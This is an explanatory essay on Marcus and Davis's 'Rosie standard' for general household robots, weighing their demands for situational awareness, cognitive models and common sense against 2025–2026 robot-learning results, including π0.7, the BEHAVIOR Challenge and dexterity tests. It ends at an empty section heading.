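# "Where's Rosie?": Marcus and Davis's standard for a general household robot

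## What "Where's Rosie?" asks of a household robot

A general household robot is one machine that does most of the ordinary chores in any home on request, without anyone having to set it up for each chore. The most familiar example is Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*, an American cartoon series that began in 1962 and follows a family living in the future. Rosie washes the dishes, vacuums, dusts and does the laundry. Journalists have long compared real robots with her. Vanian (2016) titled a piece in Fortune's technology newsletter *Rosie the Robot Won't Be Cleaning Your House Anytime Soon*. Ten years later, Fortune's *Beyond the CES hype* (2026) still used the Jetsons as the standard for home robots shown at CES, the yearly electronics fair in Las Vegas, and warned that such robots are further off than the demonstrations suggest.

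Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis use the same yardstick in *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019). Marcus is a cognitive scientist who sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016. Davis, a professor of computer science at New York University, works on commonsense reasoning, the branch of AI that tries to give machines the everyday knowledge people take for granted. Their fifth chapter, "Where's Rosie?", runs from page 95 to page 115, according to the table of contents reproduced by the bookseller Fishpond. The previous chapter covers why computers cannot read, and the next two look for a remedy in the human mind and common sense. Reading and housework are thus two case studies of the same failure. "The Rosie standard" here means the requirements Marcus and Davis set for a domestic robot.

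### Closed settings and open-ended ones

The failure has to do with the setting. According to the publisher, Penguin Random House, the book argues that AI has succeeded in closed systems with fixed rules, while the real world is complex and open-ended. Go is a closed system whose board, stones and legal moves can be described on a page. Even there, little of what a program learns transfers, as Marcus argued in an interview about the book, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 25*. He said that AlphaGo, after training on the standard board of 19 by 19 lines, would need some 30 million more games to cope with a board of 18 by 18, and that it could not recognise a stone in changed light or pick one up.

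An ordinary home is an open-ended world, meaning that nobody can list in advance all the objects, people and events it might contain. TechTalks' *Rebooting AI* (2019), a review that quotes Marcus and Davis's book, gives their conclusion that in such a world "there will never be enough data." A system that has learned from examples which action suits which situation may do well in situations close to those examples and badly in ones far from them. Homes keep producing situations far from any example, such as a child asleep under the pile of washing or a borrowed pan with a loose handle. Engineers can collect data on each such case once they have thought of it, but Marcus and Davis liken this to whack-a-mole because the next case is always one that nobody thought of. The strength of the argument depends on how far a learning system can generalize beyond its examples, which experiments can measure.

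Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Rebooting AI* offers Mars rovers as a counterexample. They already cope with terrain outside human control, choosing rocks to study and steering around hazards, because the signal delay from Earth rules out driving them remotely. They are evidence against any claim that robots work only in laboratories. But a rover can usually stop and wait for instructions, and there are no people moving things around it, as there are in a home.

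### The machines of 2019

The clearest promise of a home robot in Marcus and Davis's *Bibliography for Rebooting AI* is a CNet report of 22 June 2016 that OpenAI, then a young research laboratory, was working on a "robot butler". The bibliography serves the whole book, so an entry is evidence of what they had read, but only weak evidence of what they thought about it.

TechTalks quotes Marcus and Davis calling the Roomba, the disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, the best-selling robot of all time, with "no hands, no feet, and remarkably little brain". They also cite a 2016 Guardian story about a "poopocalypse", in which Roombas ran over pet droppings and spread them through the house. A Roomba that does this is carrying out its one behaviour correctly, but it has no way to tell that it should stop.

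Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, had more athletic machines. Marcus and Davis cite its videos of SpotMini, a four-legged robot, and Atlas, a humanoid, along with a Slate article that said a robot dog's opening a door was even more impressive than it looked. They also cite a compilation of robots falling over at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency. They credited roboticists in general with "an excellent job" of getting robots to work out where they are, and with a fairly good job on individual behaviours. Opening a door and doing a somersault are both individual behaviours.

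### The requirements, in order

*A Phenomenological Reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's Rebooting AI* (Trujillo, 2023), a philosophical critique of the book, cites it page by page. Those citations and the passages in TechTalks make it possible to put the chapter's main demands in order.

1. Location. On page 104 the authors imagine setting a robot down at a random place in a building. They regarded finding its position as a problem that robotics had largely solved.
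2. Situational awareness (pages 107–108). The robot must know what the objects in a scene "collectively mean", beyond naming each one.
3. Consequences (page 109). It must understand its own actions and what follows from them.
4. Flexibility in an open-ended world (pages 110–111). It must cope with ambiguity and with events that nobody foresaw.
5. Rich cognitive models (page 113). With these it must assess situations, predict the probable future and decide, as things change, which of many possible actions makes most sense.
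6. Common sense (page 115). It must have a broad understanding of how the world works and of what can and cannot plausibly happen.

The fifth item is central to Marcus and Davis's complaint because it covers assessing, predicting and deciding, the three abilities in which they saw the least progress.

Suppose a family asks its robot to clear the dinner table while one guest is out of the room. The robot sees a half-full plate, a napkin on the chair and a full glass. Situational awareness means recognizing that the guest intends to come back and finish eating, which takes more than labeling the three objects correctly. Predicting means expecting the guest within a few minutes, and deciding means clearing the other places first. If the guest then returns in a coat and starts saying goodbye, the meal is over and the plate can be cleared, so the robot has to change its plan halfway through the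 chore.

A cognitive model is the internal representation that would make this possible. It records things, people and their relations in a form that a system can reason over and update, so it would include an entry for the absent guest and a link from the guest to the plate. Marcus and Davis held that there could be "no safe, reliable domestic robots without rich cognitive models". Unlike their other demands, which concern what a robot must be able to do, this one concerns how engineers must build it. A machine could in principle clear tables faultlessly for years without anything they would recognise as a cognitive model, in which case it would meet their standard but disprove their claim that such models are necessary.

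Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, space, time, cause and people that nearly every adult has. Marcus's interviewer on The Jim Rutt Show read out a kitchen example from Marcus and Davis's book. A small child who sees a cheese grater for the first time can work out why the holes have sharp edges, where the cheese will drop through and which part to hold. According to Marcus and Davis, no AI at the time could properly connect an object's shape with its use in this way.

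The list barely mentions manual skill. Marcus and Davis thought physical skill was going fairly well and that the bottleneck was judgement. Rosie's chores still require manual skill, though, because dusting a shelf involves lifting the things on it.

In the book's epilogue (pages 202–203), as Trujillo reports, Marcus and Davis look forward to domestic robots practical and trustworthy enough to take over "cooking, cleaning, tidying, buying groceries". Cooking and shopping go beyond the chores they had mentioned for Rosie, and trustworthiness is a further requirement. A robot handling a hot pan could do significant harm, and Marcus and Davis think any AI system that could do so should understand the consequences of its actions and factor human well-being into its decisions.

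### Whether the standard is a test

Marcus and Davis attached no protocol, pass mark or deadline to their standard. They came closer to a test in the chapter on reading, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?*, where they took a passage about a lost wallet from a children's book and wrote questions a good reader should be able to answer. In November 2018 they put four simple questions about the story to a leading model on the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence's website. It got two right, answered one incoherently and got one wrong. On their *Rebooting AI* updates page, they reported much the same result from a second try in August 2019. That page covers experiments from page 34 to page 135 of the book, and none comes from the chapter on robots.

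They knew of attempts to devise a physical test. Their bibliography includes a 2016 article by Charles Ortiz on why AI needs a "physically embodied Turing test", a version of Alan Turing's conversation test in which the machine must also act in the world. The article appeared in a special issue of *AI Magazine* that Marcus co-edited.

Anyone applying the Rosie standard to a real robot therefore has to settle several things that Marcus and Davis left open. The table gives a lenient and a strict choice for each, and none of these choices come from the book.

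| What to fix | Lenient trial | Strict trial |
|---|---|---|
| The home | One that the robot has already mapped or practised in | One that is new to the robot and absent from its training data |
| The chores | A single chore of the maker's choice | Whatever the household asks for, from dishes to laundry |
| The length | One filmed run | Weeks of daily use, with a count of every attempt |
| The help | A remote operator may take over | Nobody steers; the household may only give instructions |
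| The damage | No record of breakages | A set limit on breakages, and no injuries |

The same robot could pass a lenient reading of the standard and fail a strict one. Marcus and Davis's wording favours the strict reading, because a robot that needs a familiar house has not coped with an open-ended world, and one that breaks things unpredictably is not trustworthy.

Folding towels is only part of the chore of doing laundry, which also includes collecting and sorting the clothes, running the machine and putting everything away. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported on 12 October 2026 that no robot system could yet reliably handle the whole process, and that folding alone remained a challenge.

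Human help is the condition that is easiest to hide in a video of a robot. A robot acts autonomously when no person steers it during the task. Under teleoperation, a person controls it from a distance, often through a virtual-reality headset, and the two can look identical on video. An operator who takes over only for the hard parts supplies the judgement that Marcus and Davis found missing, so a trial that allows this measures the robot and the operator together.

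Some arithmetic shows how demanding "reliable" is. Suppose a robot attempts twenty chores a day and gets each one right 99 times in 100, with each failure independent of the others. Its chance of getting through a week without a failure is 0.99 to the power of 140, or about 24 percent. Few households will mind if the failures are socks in the wrong drawer, but ruling out serious accidents takes a long trial. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot causes fewer than one serious accident per 1,000 chores, a tester needs about 3,000 chores without any, which takes five months at twenty a day. Marcus made the same point about driverless cars on The Jim Rutt Show, saying that even a million miles without an accident would be too small a sample to prove them as safe as human drivers. He and Davis call the difference between working most of the time and working nearly always the "robustness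 gap". It matters much more for a machine that handles knives than for one that recommends books.

### The "wish list" objection

Besides the missing test conditions, Trujillo objects that the book's formula for giving machines common sense and deep understanding reads more like a "wish list" than a guide to progress. In Trujillo's view, Marcus and Davis describe what people can do and note that machines cannot do it, but offer no concrete way to give machines those abilities. Trujillo also faults them for never defining intelligence and for not addressing whether a machine could have the general, human kind at all.

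Much of this is fair as a criticism of the book's recipe. Marcus and Davis do propose an order of work, starting with systems that represent time, space, causality, objects and people, then adding powerful ways of reasoning, connecting these to perception, manipulation and language, and finally building a learning system that draws on all of it. But they could not say how to carry out most of those steps, and they admitted that the tools would have to come together "in ways we have yet to discover".

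Trujillo's objection has less force against the Rosie standard. A customer can specify a bridge without knowing how to build one, and a list of what a household robot must do is useful even if Marcus and Davis are wrong about the engineering. The standard also doesn't need a definition of intelligence, because a household can see whether the dishes are clean and the cat is unharmed. The objection does hold for cognitive models and deep understanding, which nobody can check by watching a robot work.

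Marcus also tried to build part of what the book prescribes. In June 2019 he and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the Roomba's maker iRobot, announced the start-up Robust.AI with three others (Crowe, 2019, *Robust AI building common sense toolbox for robots*). Marcus was chief executive and Brooks chief technology officer. They planned to combine deep learning with symbolic AI, the older approach that works with explicit facts and rules, in a software layer that would give robots common sense. If a robot's vision system could not tell a bed from a couch, for instance, the software would consider which room the robot was in. The venture gave Marcus a commercial stake in the claim that deep learning alone would not be enough, as it did Brooks, who praised the book when it was published. Their co-founder Henrik Christensen named construction, delivery and manufacturing as likely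 first markets and expected the home to come "much later", because margins there are so small. Robust.AI now builds robots for warehouses.

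## Understanding the scene and planning the work

An invented example, not taken from Marcus and Davis's book, shows what situational awareness, prediction and planning involve. After dinner, the host tells the robot to clear the table. Among the dirty plates are a half-full glass and a child's drawing, and one guest has fallen asleep in a chair with an elbow next to the glass.

| Step | What to recognise | What to infer | Why at this point | When to revise |
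|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide the glass away from the elbow | A half-full glass and a person with closed eyes | The guest is asleep, may move, and may still want the drink | A spill would soak the drawing | The guest wakes and reaches for it |
| Put the drawing on a dry shelf | Paper with crayon marks between two plates | A child made it, and the family will want to keep it | Stacking the plates could smear it | The child takes it back |
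| Clear the plates farthest from the guest | Dirty plates, some with food on them | The meal is over, but large leftovers may be worth saving | Nothing fragile is in the way any more | Someone sits down to eat more |
| Clear the guest's own place | A plate under the guest's arm | Pulling it out would wake the guest | Waiting does no harm | The guest wakes |

Suppose the guest wakes after the second step. The labels for the scene (person, glass, plates, paper) stay the same, but the robot can now ask about the drink and take the guest's plate, and it no longer has to work quietly. The robot could also satisfy the host's literal instruction by throwing out the drawing with the napkins. The host did not mention the drawing because any adult would have known to keep it.

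### The argument for cognitive models

Marcus and Davis acknowledged that neural networks were getting better at identifying what a robot sees. But they argued, according to Shortform's summary, that these systems could not determine how objects relate to one another or how a scene might change from one moment to the next. They proposed rich cognitive models to address this.

Trujillo quotes three principles that Marcus and Davis wanted engineers to keep in mind when building a household robot: abstraction, compositionality and the tracking of individuals. At the dinner table, abstraction would let the robot treat a tumbler and a mug alike as things people drink from. Compositionality would let it understand a new situation as a combination of familiar parts, such as a sleeping person's drink next to a drawing. Tracking individuals would let it keep track of which glass is the guest's after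 someone puts a bowl in front of it. The robot's reasoning also had to work with knowledge that is "complex, uncertain, and incomplete".

Marcus and Davis argue that the right action depends on relations and expected events, which labels leave out, and that these combine in too many ways to learn one by one. They infer that a robot needs an explicit model in which changing one fact, such as whether the guest is asleep, changes every conclusion that depends on it. This last step is the most open to challenge, because a neural network might form something equivalent during training without being designed to.

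### Why a robot cannot simulate everything

An obvious way to predict consequences is to simulate them. Davis and Marcus (2016), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, examined how far that can go. A simulator starts from a detailed description of a scene, applies the laws of physics to work out the scene a moment later, and repeats. For a falling ball at height x with upward velocity v, each time step Δ gives

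x(t + Δ) = x(t) + Δ · v(t)

v(t + Δ) = v(t) − Δ · g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The program stops when x reaches zero.

Even simple cases need care to simulate. A compact disc dropped flat onto another from a metre up lands at about 4.5 metres per second, so with a time step longer than a third of a millisecond, the simulated discs can pass through each other. Household materials are harder still. Davis and Marcus point out that an ordinary home has perhaps a dozen kinds of cutting tool, and that good physical models of how they cut would be hard to find.

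They concluded that simulation works best when the task is prediction, the information is complete, the physical theory is good and the scales of time and space are not extreme. At a dinner table the information is incomplete, since nobody can tell the robot exactly how much the leftovers weigh or how the sleeping guest will move next. People can reason with much less information than a simulation needs. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) gives the example of an eel in a closed fish tank. Anyone can conclude that the eel will stay in the tank, without knowing how eels swim. A rule such as "an object in a closed container remains in the container" gives that conclusion in one step, however violently the eel moves.

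Both papers are mainly about inefficiency and missing information. According to Shortform, Marcus and Davis also argue in their book that a robot at work has too little time to simulate all the actions open to it. Some arithmetic supports them. A robot can clear twelve items from a table in 12 factorial, or about 479 million, different orders. At a thousandth of a second per order, simulating them all would take five and a half days, even without considering the many ways to grip each item.

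But a robot needs only a good order, and a planning program can discard most of the bad ones without simulating them. The argument rules out exhaustive simulation, but not predicting a few likely outcomes, which is roughly what some robots of 2026 do.

### How vision-language-action models work

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on large collections of images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots doing chores. Many of these systems, including Figure's Helix and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (both from 2025), use a large model to interpret the scene and a smaller, faster one to produce movement.

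The American company Physical Intelligence has described its own version in detail. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, set out a system of about 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It works in four stages:

1. A high-level model turns the request into a short subtask. Given "clean the kitchen", for example, it might produce "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator can then draw what the cameras should show once the robot has made progress. It builds on a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned from web images, and it draws a new picture when the subtask changes or after four seconds.
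3. A vision-language model of 4 billion parameters takes in up to four camera views, recent frames, the subtask and any generated pictures.
4. An "action expert" of 860 million parameters produces the next 50 movement commands.

Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so each batch covers one second. The robot uses only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a newer batch, so it corrects its movements two or three times a second, which is fast enough to react to a slipping plate. The first stage determines whether the robot treats the drawing as rubbish.

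No stage of the system has to keep a list of the objects and people in the room. The system's visual memory consists of up to six past frames taken a second apart, and the high-level model also receives the history of earlier subtasks. A glass that has been hidden behind a bowl for a minute would not appear in the frames, and it would be in the history only if an earlier subtask had mentioned it. Still, Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 did as well as or better than earlier models that the company had tuned specifically for tasks requiring memory.

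The training data also included failed attempts. People scored the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, and the network received these labels along with the images. When the robot is running, its operators ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. This way, the network can learn from bad examples without copying them.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Marcus and Davis expected learning systems to do badly in situations far from their training examples. Working in an unfamiliar home is a fair first test of that prediction. Physical Intelligence tested *π0.5* (2025), an earlier model in the same series, on robots in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and they succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home. The sample is small and the chores are short, but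 the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems merely replay familiar scenes.

π0.7 was tested in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not seen before. Each trial was a sequence of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying, using furniture and wiping up spills. Ai and colleagues report a high success rate overall and a large improvement on the company's two previous models. Because the instructions already broke each job into steps, the trials are better evidence of understanding than of planning.

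Other trials used unusual wording, such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup". To find the spoon, the robot must connect an object with its use. In 2019, Marcus and Davis thought no AI could properly make a similar connection for a cheese grater. π0.7 handled such requests better than its predecessors, and better still with the generated pictures.

In the training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In a further experiment, Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, and π0.7 was much more likely than the older models to comply. This is real progress in following instructions, but it is weaker evidence of common sense, because a household would want a robot to ask before it put the dishes in the bin. The child's drawing poses the same problem, because the wording of that request is also a poor guide to what the host wants.

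For some new chores, a person still supplied the plan. For example, a coach talked the robot through each step of putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. The developers can then train the high-level model on the coaching so that it gives the instructions itself. This is a convenient way to teach a robot, but a person has to notice that the robot needs coaching.

### Long chores in simulation

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition based at Stanford University, tests longer jobs. Its 2026 round had 100 household tasks in seven simulated homes, with 20,000 demonstrations by people operating a simulated robot. Unlike the air fryer trial, it allows no coaching during the task.

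The organizers rank entries by Q-score, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the fraction of a task's goals that the robot achieves. Full success requires achieving all of them. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by the team that came second, gives the official results. The winning team, The North Star, scored 0.683 and fully completed 48.2 percent of its attempts. The 2025 winner scored 0.260 and fully completed 12.4 percent, on half as many tasks and with a more generous time limit. The rate of full success therefore roughly quadrupled in a year, even though the test became harder.

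He and colleagues also published results for each chore from three rounds of their own tests. Those closest to clearing up after dinner are mixed:

| Chore | Full successes in 30 attempts | Mean Q-score |
|---|---|---|
| Putting dishes away after cleaning | 26 | 0.94 |
| Putting dirty dishes in the sink | 16 | 0.81 |
| Clearing food from the table into the fridge | 14 | 0.71 |
| Boxing food after dinner | 13 | 0.61 |
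| Cleaning up plates and food | 12 | 0.58 |
| Setting the table | 7 | 0.67 |
| Picking up toys | 0 | 0.45 |

Another entry, described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), did about as well at boxing food, succeeding in five of ten attempts. A household would want several of these chores done in a row. If success with the dishes and success with the leftovers were independent, He and colleagues' system would get both right only about one time in four.

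The same system's full success rate rose from about 41 percent to 79.5 percent when He and colleagues took the best result for each starting arrangement from all their past tests. This difference between the system's usual and best performance is the robustness gap that Marcus and Davis described.

BEHAVIOR also requires little adaptation to novelty, because every entrant had 200 demonstrations of each task to learn from. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), who came ninth, gave their network a learned code for each task instead of an instruction. Small departures from the demonstrations could still lower scores. On a bacon-cooking task, their score fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten trials, the tray of bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in the demonstrations. The lower position probably contributed,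 although the other three trials failed too.

### Where the failures arise

One difficulty is that a network without memory, given only the current image, may be unable to determine which step comes next. A closed fridge, for example, looks the same before and after the leftovers go in. The Robot Learning Collective, which won the 2025 round, identified this as a central difficulty and added a separate estimate of how far the task had progressed. Many later entrants did the same. The benefit can be modest. In one comparison by He and colleagues, replacing a simple clock with a learned estimate raised the rate of full success from 25.2 to 26.9 percent.

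Robots also need to recover from errors. The demonstrations show people succeeding, so they contain almost no examples of what to do after dropping something. Larchenko and colleagues found that many attempts ended after a single failed grasp. Yet their 2026 model tried to recover more often than its predecessor, without any training on recoveries. It picked up a beetroot it had dropped and carried on. After putting a bin down too early, it dropped the can straight in instead of lifting the bin again. Larchenko and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of situations in 100 tasks.

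The reviewers also watched attempts at ten tasks and labelled the cause of each failure. Clumsy picking and placing caused about 30 failures in each year. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13 to about 7. In a typical case, a robot arrives at the fridge with both hands full and cannot continue. The reviewers attributed a few failures to reasoning, such as when a robot did not see that it should take a knife by the handle.

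BEHAVIOR gives each task a fixed set of goals, so a robot cannot fail by misreading what the household wants. This leaves out most of the judgement that Marcus and Davis saw as the bottleneck, so the finding that physical handling is the main problem is only weak evidence against their view.

### Do robots need hand-built models?

The best evidence against Marcus and Davis's prescription is how much everyday knowledge, such as the connection between spoons and soup, models now learn from training alone, without engineers writing rules. Models can also learn to predict. Performance improved substantially when He and colleagues switched from a vision-language-action model to a "world action model", a network of 16 billion parameters that predicts future camera images together with movements. They also cite an experiment by Yuan and colleagues on a similar model, in which removing video prediction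 from training reduced performance more than switching it off while the robot worked. If that holds generally, a robot can benefit from having learned to predict without spending time on simulation as it works.

Defenders of cognitive models can point to the parts that engineers had to add. For example, He and colleagues supplemented their network with a progress estimator, separate modules for picking, placing, opening and closing, and rules for when a gripper should stay open. Even an accurate record of progress did not always help. In a book-packing task, Larchenko and colleagues confirmed that their system had identified the right stage, yet the robot still sometimes reached for the books before positioning the box. An explicit model is supposed to prevent this kind of failure to act on available information.

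Larchenko and colleagues' other experiment partly supports both sides. For 14 difficult tasks, they handed control to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model that became available in September 2026. It practised each task beforehand, wrote down what worked, and then controlled the robot with short programs that measured where objects were. Its mean Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary network. The comparison favours Astra because the team chose tasks on which the network was weak. Even so, the gain is large. It came from a system that keeps written notes and measured positions, much as Marcus and Davis would have wanted, except that a learned model wrote the notes itself.

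It was also very slow. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the events in the simulation, and cost tens of dollars. The simulator paused whenever Astra was computing its next move, but in a real home, a sleeping guest with an elbow next to a glass could knock it over while the robot was still computing. Marcus and Davis's point about time therefore applies to explicit reasoning as well as to simulation.

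On this evidence, Marcus and Davis were right that a household robot must keep track of more than labels, but probably wrong that engineers have to build the framework for this by hand. It is still unclear whether learned models can do it reliably. A direct test would change one fact halfway through a chore, for example by waking the guest or moving the glass behind a bowl, and check whether the robot changed every action that depended on that fact. BEHAVIOR does not test this because its goals are fixed.

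## Grasping, touching and moving safely

Marcus and Davis saw judgement, rather than physical skill, as the bottleneck for household robots. *Robo Sapiens* (Ash and Hans, 2023) quotes their line from page 106 that labelling the objects in a scene is "less than half the battle", and they considered the rest to be understanding.

Many roboticists would reverse that ranking. Matt Mason of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in Discover, wrote that the "number one lesson" of robotics is that manipulation is hard. Manipulation here means changing the position or state of objects through actions such as grasping, pushing, pouring and folding.

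### Why dishes and laundry are hard to handle

People seldom notice how hard it is to handle objects because they do it so well. Chess and mathematics turned out to be easier for machines than picking up a chess piece, a mismatch roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) adds that written knowledge helps little, because nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan or could put the skill into words.

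Wet dishes show the problem in its simplest form. Two fingertips can hold a glass only if friction carries its weight:

2 · μ · N ≥ m · g

where N is the force with which each finger presses, μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the glass's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a glass of 300 grams. With a dry surface and μ at 0.6, each finger must press with about 2.5 newtons. If soapy water lowers μ to 0.1, each must press with about 15 newtons, six times as hard, and a thin glass may not survive that. A camera sees nearly the same glass both times. In the words of UW College of Engineering's *Good grips* (2025), a grasp has to be "simultaneously forceful and delicate".

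Cloth is also hard to handle because it can bunch up in countless ways, whereas a wooden block can rest on only six sides. Pulling one sleeve out of a laundry basket may drag other garments along. Some tasks also involve handling objects that are out of sight. Brooks, who founded Robust.AI with Marcus, wrote in an earlier essay that he can pull his car keys out of his pocket without looking, but that he won't let a robot try this soon.

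### Brooks's argument from touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argued that the leading humanoid companies were training their robots on the wrong data. Figure planned to use first-person video of people doing chores. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts.

The companies base their hope on what machine learning has achieved in speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks replies that in all three fields, engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to keep compressed speech intelligible. Image networks preserve information about which pixels are neighbours, and language models start from text cut into pieces of words. Engineers have no such tradition for touch, and no established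 way to record, store or replay it.

Human skill with the hands depends on touch. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetized, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, while sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force. Video doesn't record these sensations, so a network trained on it learns only from the movements they guided. Brooks concludes that such training will not produce dexterity, and expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more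 than ten years away.

He also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of thing. Most learn a policy, which maps current sensor readings to an immediate action. People seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch, as when someone feels through a bag for keys, rejects a pen and keeps searching.

The match experiment is weaker evidence that robots need touch than it seems. The woman had learned to strike matches with feeling in her fingertips, and she still lit one without it. One reader commented under Brooks's essay that a robot that never had touch might learn to rely on other cues. Another pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and well short of what factory work or nursing requires. He also concedes that language models became fluent without the experience of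 the world that everyone had expected them to need, which is a reason to be cautious about calling any kind of data indispensable. He has a stake in the dispute, because his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it does.

### Holson's fifteen tasks

In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI, proposed a "Humanoid Olympic Games" that is a good test of the argument. It has fifteen chores, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five events. Holson chose tasks he thought would defeat robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch, and he expected the hardest to go unsolved for a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. That count seems to include peeling an orange, which the robot did with a forbidden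 tool.

| Event | Gold-medal task | What Physical Intelligence's robots did |
|---|---|---|
| Full body | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Completed it |
| Laundry | Turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it up | Could not try, because the gripper does not fit inside a sleeve; turned a sock inside out for silver |
| Basic tool use | Use a key | Completed it, after picking the key up from a table instead of taking it from a person |
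| Finger tips | Peel an orange | Needed a metal tool, so the company did not count it; used a dog-waste bag for silver |
| Slippery when wet | Clean a greasy pan with water and a sponge | Completed it |

The company started from its general model π0.6 and trained it further on each task, in most cases with under nine hours of new data. It describes the results as initial solutions. On average, the robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and got 72 percent of the way through a task. These averages cover all the tasks, so they don't show how often the robots cleaned the pan or turned the key. If attempts were independent, a robot with a 52 percent success rate that could try again would succeed within three attempts about 89 percent of the time. That may be good enough for turning a key, but trying again doesn't help if the robot drops a glass and breaks it.

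The robots had no force sensors, but cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers, recorded how things bent. When a robot spreads peanut butter, the images show the knife flexing and the bread squashing, and the network learns how much squashing is right. Force is therefore visible when something soft is in view. If a rubber fingertip gives by a millimetre for every two newtons, a camera that detects half a millimetre of movement can detect one newton. The images give little information about force when a hard gripper touches a hard plate, and none inside a pocket, where the camera can't see.

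Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. For tasks involving keys and peanut butter, at least, the results count against Brooks's view that visual data alone cannot be enough. They do less damage to his case against Figure and Tesla, because Physical Intelligence's robots learned from demonstrations in which a person operated the robot, which include the robot's own movements. The robots also succeeded only about half the time, which is far from human dexterity.

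There is little information on speed. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a Chinese firm peeled the orange, unlocked the door and turned the sock up to 35 percent faster than Physical Intelligence, with 30 percent fewer training samples. Because the speed figure is relative, a household can't work out from it how many minutes turning a sock takes.

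RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry trial at a working business, Sea Breeze Cleaners, where π0.6 controlled a Weave Robotics robot and ran without human help 92 percent of the time. At that rate, the robot would need about 38 minutes of help in an eight-hour day. The figure doesn't measure how well the robot folded. In a separate warehouse trial, the model packed 165 items an hour, or about one every 22 seconds.

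Today's robots are unusually well suited to folding laundry. Holson, whom Brooks quotes at length, points out that towels and T-shirts need only a pinch grip that the cameras can see, little force at the wrist and a precision of one to three centimetres. Using a key takes much finer control, so unlocking a door is better evidence of manual skill than folding towels.

### Touch sensors and practice

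Some companies are now building the sense of touch that Brooks found missing. In July 2026, the robotics company 1X presented a new hand for NEO, its humanoid home robot. The hand is waterproof and has 22 powered joints in the fingers and palm and three more at the wrist. 1X's *NEO’s Hands* (2026) explains that most robot hands drive their fingers through gears with ratios of 100 to 1 or more, and that friction in the gears absorbs contact forces before they reach the motor. NEO's hand motors sit in the forearm and pull tendons at ratios of roughly 5 to 1 up to 15 to 1, so a push on a finger travels back to the motor, which can measure it. Sensors in the skin measure the place and pressure of contact, and also shear, the sideways pull that indicates a slip. A robot holding the soapy glass needs this information to tighten its grip in time.

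1X claims that the hand matches or exceeds people at fine manipulation and that data is "the only barrier" left. Its evidence is a series of demonstrations, such as taking coins from a wallet and pouring tea, but it gives no success rates. The data barrier is also large because, as Brooks points out, nobody has a store of recorded touch to learn from. NEO's hands could help build one, because every grasp records the forces involved and 1X says it can make 10,000 hands this year. On the main question, whether robots need touch, 1X sides with Brooks. It says vision alone is insufficient for many tasks with small, transparent, soft or hidden objects. Figure has also added palm cameras and touch sensors to its robot, according to Sacra's *Hardware-Software Co-Design Enables Dexterity*.

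Practice is another remedy, because a robot that only copies demonstrations never learns which of its own habits cause failures. Under reinforcement learning, it attempts the chore many times and shifts towards whatever earned a reward. Physical Intelligence introduced a version called π*0.6 in November 2025 to raise success rates and hourly output. The company did not push for the highest possible success rate on Holson's tasks, so its robots can probably do better than 52 percent. TechTalks noted in 2019 that reinforcement learning works well when goals are limited but starts to break down when a robot must choose between conflicting ones. Practice suits turning a sock right side out, where success is clear, much better than deciding whether to wake a sleeping guest.

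Neither remedy has yet solved the problem. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, judges that vision-language-action models are still far from reliably doing chores that combine many steps, fast movement and careful use of force.

### Standing near a walking robot

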